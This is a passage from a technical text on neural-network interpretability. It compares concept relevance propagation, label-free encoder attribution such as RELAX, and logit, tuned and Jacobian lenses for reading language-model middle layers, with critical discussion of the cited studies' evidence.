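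The same distinction affects how people find out what a unit represents. They usually look at the dataset images that activate the unit most. Achtibat and colleagues instead select the images in which the unit is most relevant to a class, a method they call relevance maximization. For a group of filters in another layer of VGG-16, the most activating images suggested that the filters represented white strokes, while the most relevant images showed that the model mainly used them for written characters.

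Those characters included watermarks. Many photographs of safes had a watermark, and the filters helped the model to recognise them. A search for other classes in which one of these filters was relevant found watermarked photographs of whistles, mops and can openers. But the model also used the filter for a puma's whiskers and for spider webs, so deleting it could have damaged legitimate predictions. When Achtibat and colleagues switched off the 20 filters most relevant to the watermark on one safe, the model could still recognise the safe from other features.

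They also ran a user study with two classifiers, one of which had learned to rely on a thick black border around the image. Each participant saw explanations from only one method and judged whether the border had influenced the prediction. There were 25 participants per method, and guessing would be correct 50% of the time.

| Explanation | Correct when the border mattered | Correct when it did not |
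|---|---|---|
| CRP with reference images | 89.1% | 72.6% |
| Grad-CAM | 74.9% | 52.6% |
| Integrated Gradients | 53.7% | 49.7% |

The advantage is large, but the CRP group saw reference images as well as maps, so the study does not show how much filtering by unit contributed. Participants also knew which flaw to look for. Those who saw CRP explanations rated them the least clear, and those who saw Integrated Gradients were the most confident in their answers, although they did no better than chance.

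### Whole representations without labels

Many networks have no classes to explain. An encoder, for example, turns an image into a list of numbers, its representation, for later use in tasks such as grouping similar images. Explaining one of those numbers is rarely useful, because we usually don't know what it stands for.

Crabbé and van der Schaar use similarity to the input's own representation instead. If $f$ is the encoder and $x$ is the input, the score is

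$$g(\tilde{x}) = f(x) \cdot f(\tilde{x})$$

The attribution method varies $\tilde{x}$, which starts as a copy of $x$, while $f(x)$ stays fixed. If the method is linear in the score, the result is the sum of the attributions for all the units, each multiplied by the unit's activation, so inactive units contribute nothing. If the method's credits normally add up to the score minus a baseline, they now add up to $\lVert f(x) \rVert^2$, the squared length of the representation, minus a baseline. In the toy model, the pixels' credits of 1.75 and 1.25 add up to 3, which is $1^2 + 1^2 + 1^2$.

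At the actual input, the gradient of $g$ is exactly half the gradient of the representation's squared length. A method that uses only this gradient therefore misses some changes to the representation. For example, a pixel that raises one unit and lowers an equally active unit by the same amount receives zero attribution. Temperature Scope, which also follows the direction of the hidden state itself, has the same limitation.

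Crabbé and van der Schaar tested the score on encoders for handwritten digits, heart recordings and small photographs. Masking the features with the most credit moved the representation much further than masking random features did, and Integrated Gradients did best on all three encoders. This is good evidence that the method finds influential features, because the test measures changes in the representation's direction as well as its length.

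They then compared encoders trained on digits for different tasks: reconstructing the image, removing noise and filling in missing parts. The correlations between their maps ranged from 0.31 to 0.39. The maps of a network trained to classify the digits had similar correlations with these, from 0.32 to 0.44. The tasks seem to lead networks to use different pixels, but separate training runs on the same task could also produce different maps. The correlation between such runs would show how much of the difference comes from the task.

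Wickstrøm, Trosten and colleagues (2021), in *RELAX*, measure similarity by the angle between two representations and ignore their length. The cosine similarity of a representation with itself is 1, the highest possible value, so its gradient at the original image is zero. This is the same obstacle that Fisher Scope faced with the KL divergence. RELAX avoids gradients by masking the image at random many times. The importance of pixel $(i,j)$ is

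$$R_{ij} = \mathbb{E}_M\left[s(h, \bar{h})\, M_{ij}\right]$$

where $h$ is the representation of the full image, $\bar{h}$ is the representation of the masked image, $s$ is their cosine similarity, and $M_{ij}$ runs from 0 for a hidden pixel to 1 for a visible one. A pixel scores highly if the representation stays similar when the pixel is visible.

Suppose an image has two halves and four equally likely masks. The similarity is 1 with both halves visible, 0.9 with only the left, 0.3 with only the right and 0.2 with neither. The left half scores (1 + 0.9)/4 = 0.475 and the right half scores (1 + 0.3)/4 = 0.325. Even a half with no effect would get a positive score, so only the differences between pixels' scores are informative, and the scores do not add up to a meaningful total.

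Wickstrøm and colleagues used 3,000 masks per image and write that this keeps the error below 0.01 with 99% probability. By their own formula, that guarantee requires about 26,500 masks. Using 3,000 guarantees only an error below about 0.03 with the same probability, although the actual error may be smaller.

RELAX was compared with three gradient methods on three encoders: one trained with labels and two trained without, SimCLR and SwAV. The pointing game, run here on PASCAL VOC photographs, records how often the pixel given the most credit falls on an annotated object. Monotonicity measures how closely the credit given to pixels matches their importance to a classifier. Higher scores are better on both.

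| Encoder | Pointing game, best gradient method | Pointing game, RELAX | Monotonicity, best gradient method | Monotonicity, RELAX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained with labels | 67.1 | 72.6 | 15.4 | 18.3 |
| SimCLR | 60.1 | 68.7 | 15.3 | 20.2 |
| SwAV | 60.0 | 67.8 | 14.6 | 21.3 |

RELAX scored best in every comparison, but the baselines were weak. The gradient methods explained the plain average of all the numbers in the representation, which gives an inactive unit as much weight as a very active one and lets opposite effects cancel. Using Crabbé and van der Schaar's score instead would make the comparison fairer. The monotonicity test also used a separate classifier, AlexNet, so it doesn't directly test whether the pixels mattered to the encoder. In a user study, 13 people chose their preferred explanation for each of ten images. RELAX and a variant that removes uncertain pixels together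 received 108 of the 130 votes, but the votes measure preference rather than accuracy.

The maps can still show differences between encoders that a single accuracy figure does not. For a photograph with one bird in front and another in the background, all three encoders relied on the bird in front, but SimCLR made little use of the background bird. Neither RELAX nor the score of Crabbé and van der Schaar can show whether the background bird would affect a later classification, because that depends on the classifier that uses the representation.

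### Reading a middle layer as a prediction

In a language model, a middle layer can also be translated into words. Each layer adds an update to a running hidden state. The logit lens treats the state after an earlier layer, $h_\ell$, as if the remaining layers added nothing, and converts it straight into logits with the model's own normalisation and unembedding matrix, $W_U$:

$$\text{LogitLens}(h_\ell) = \text{Norm}(h_\ell)\,W_U$$

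The result is a provisional ranking of the whole vocabulary. Apart from the normalisation, each token's provisional logit is the hidden state projected onto that token's direction. A user could choose one of these logits as the score to explain and trace it back to the prompt.

The top-ranked token in this list may differ from the final prediction simply because later layers still add to the logits. Suppose a network adds the contributions of $x_1$ and $x_3$ to the toy logits in its early layers and the contribution of $x_2$ in its last. Halfway through, the logits for A, B and C are 2, 2.5 and 0, so the lens ranks B first. The last layer adds 1 to A's logit, so the network predicts A, with a logit of 3 against 2.5 for B.

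The logit lens can also misrepresent what a layer encodes. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, found that models may represent the same information differently at different depths, while $W_U$ fits only the last layer. In BLOOM and OPT 125M, the lens's top-ranked token was often the input token in more than half of the layers. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, the lens also systematically favoured some tokens. Averaged over many texts, its predictions differed from the final ones by a KL divergence of 4 to 5 bits at most layers. By the same measure, the final predictions of two Pythia models of very different sizes differed by only 0.0068 bits.

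Their tuned lens first translates the hidden state into the form that the last layer uses:

$$\text{TunedLens}(h_\ell) = \text{LogitLens}(A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell)$$

Each layer has its own matrix $A_\ell$ and vector $b_\ell$. Belrose and colleagues trained them to minimise the KL divergence from the model's final prediction, without changing the model. At every depth in the models they tested, the tuned lens was much less biased than the logit lens and predicted the text better.

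However, that training objective makes the tuned lens a forecast of the output, which may not be what the middle layer is working on. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee and colleagues, 2026) proposes a Jacobian lens, which replaces the remaining layers with their average effect:

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right], \qquad \text{lens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{Norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big)$$

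The average covers 1,000 prompts and all pairs of positions with $t' \ge t$. The lens therefore ranks words by how strongly a hidden state tends to make the model produce them, now or later in the text. If $J_\ell$ is the identity, the formula reduces to the logit lens.

In one test, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to copy a sentence about a painting while working out $3^2 - 2$. Partway through the word "crookedly", the Jacobian lens showed "arithmetic" in earlier layers, then "nine", then "seven". In the last few layers, it showed "edly", the next piece of the word. The middle layers held the intermediate steps of a separate task, rather than a bad guess at the next token. Gurnee and colleagues found that on prompts with unspoken steps like these, the tuned lens tended to skip the steps and show the output instead.

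The Jacobian lens can identify only concepts that correspond to a single token, and its results are mostly uninterpretable in about the first third of the model. The same technique can describe a sparse autoencoder feature as a combination of a few token directions, but such combinations typically account for no more than 10% of the variation in a layer's activations.

Gurnee and colleagues tested whether that small part affects the model's output. They prompted the model to think of an item from a category, such as a sport, and then name it. They took the representations of the chosen item and of an alternative, and split each into a part made of token directions and a remainder. They then swapped each part separately, scaling both changes to the same size. Swapping the token-direction part put the alternative among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5%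 for the remainder. Some advantage was expected because the lens selects directions for their effect on words, but the difference is large.

A word in the readout still may not have affected the token the model produces at that point. In another copying test, the model had to concentrate on citrus fruits, and "orange" topped the readout across a range of layers while the model continued to write "crookedly". The lens uses an average over many prompts, so it cannot show whether "orange" influenced this output. Testing that would require removing the "orange" direction from the hidden state and checking whether the probability of "edly" changes.
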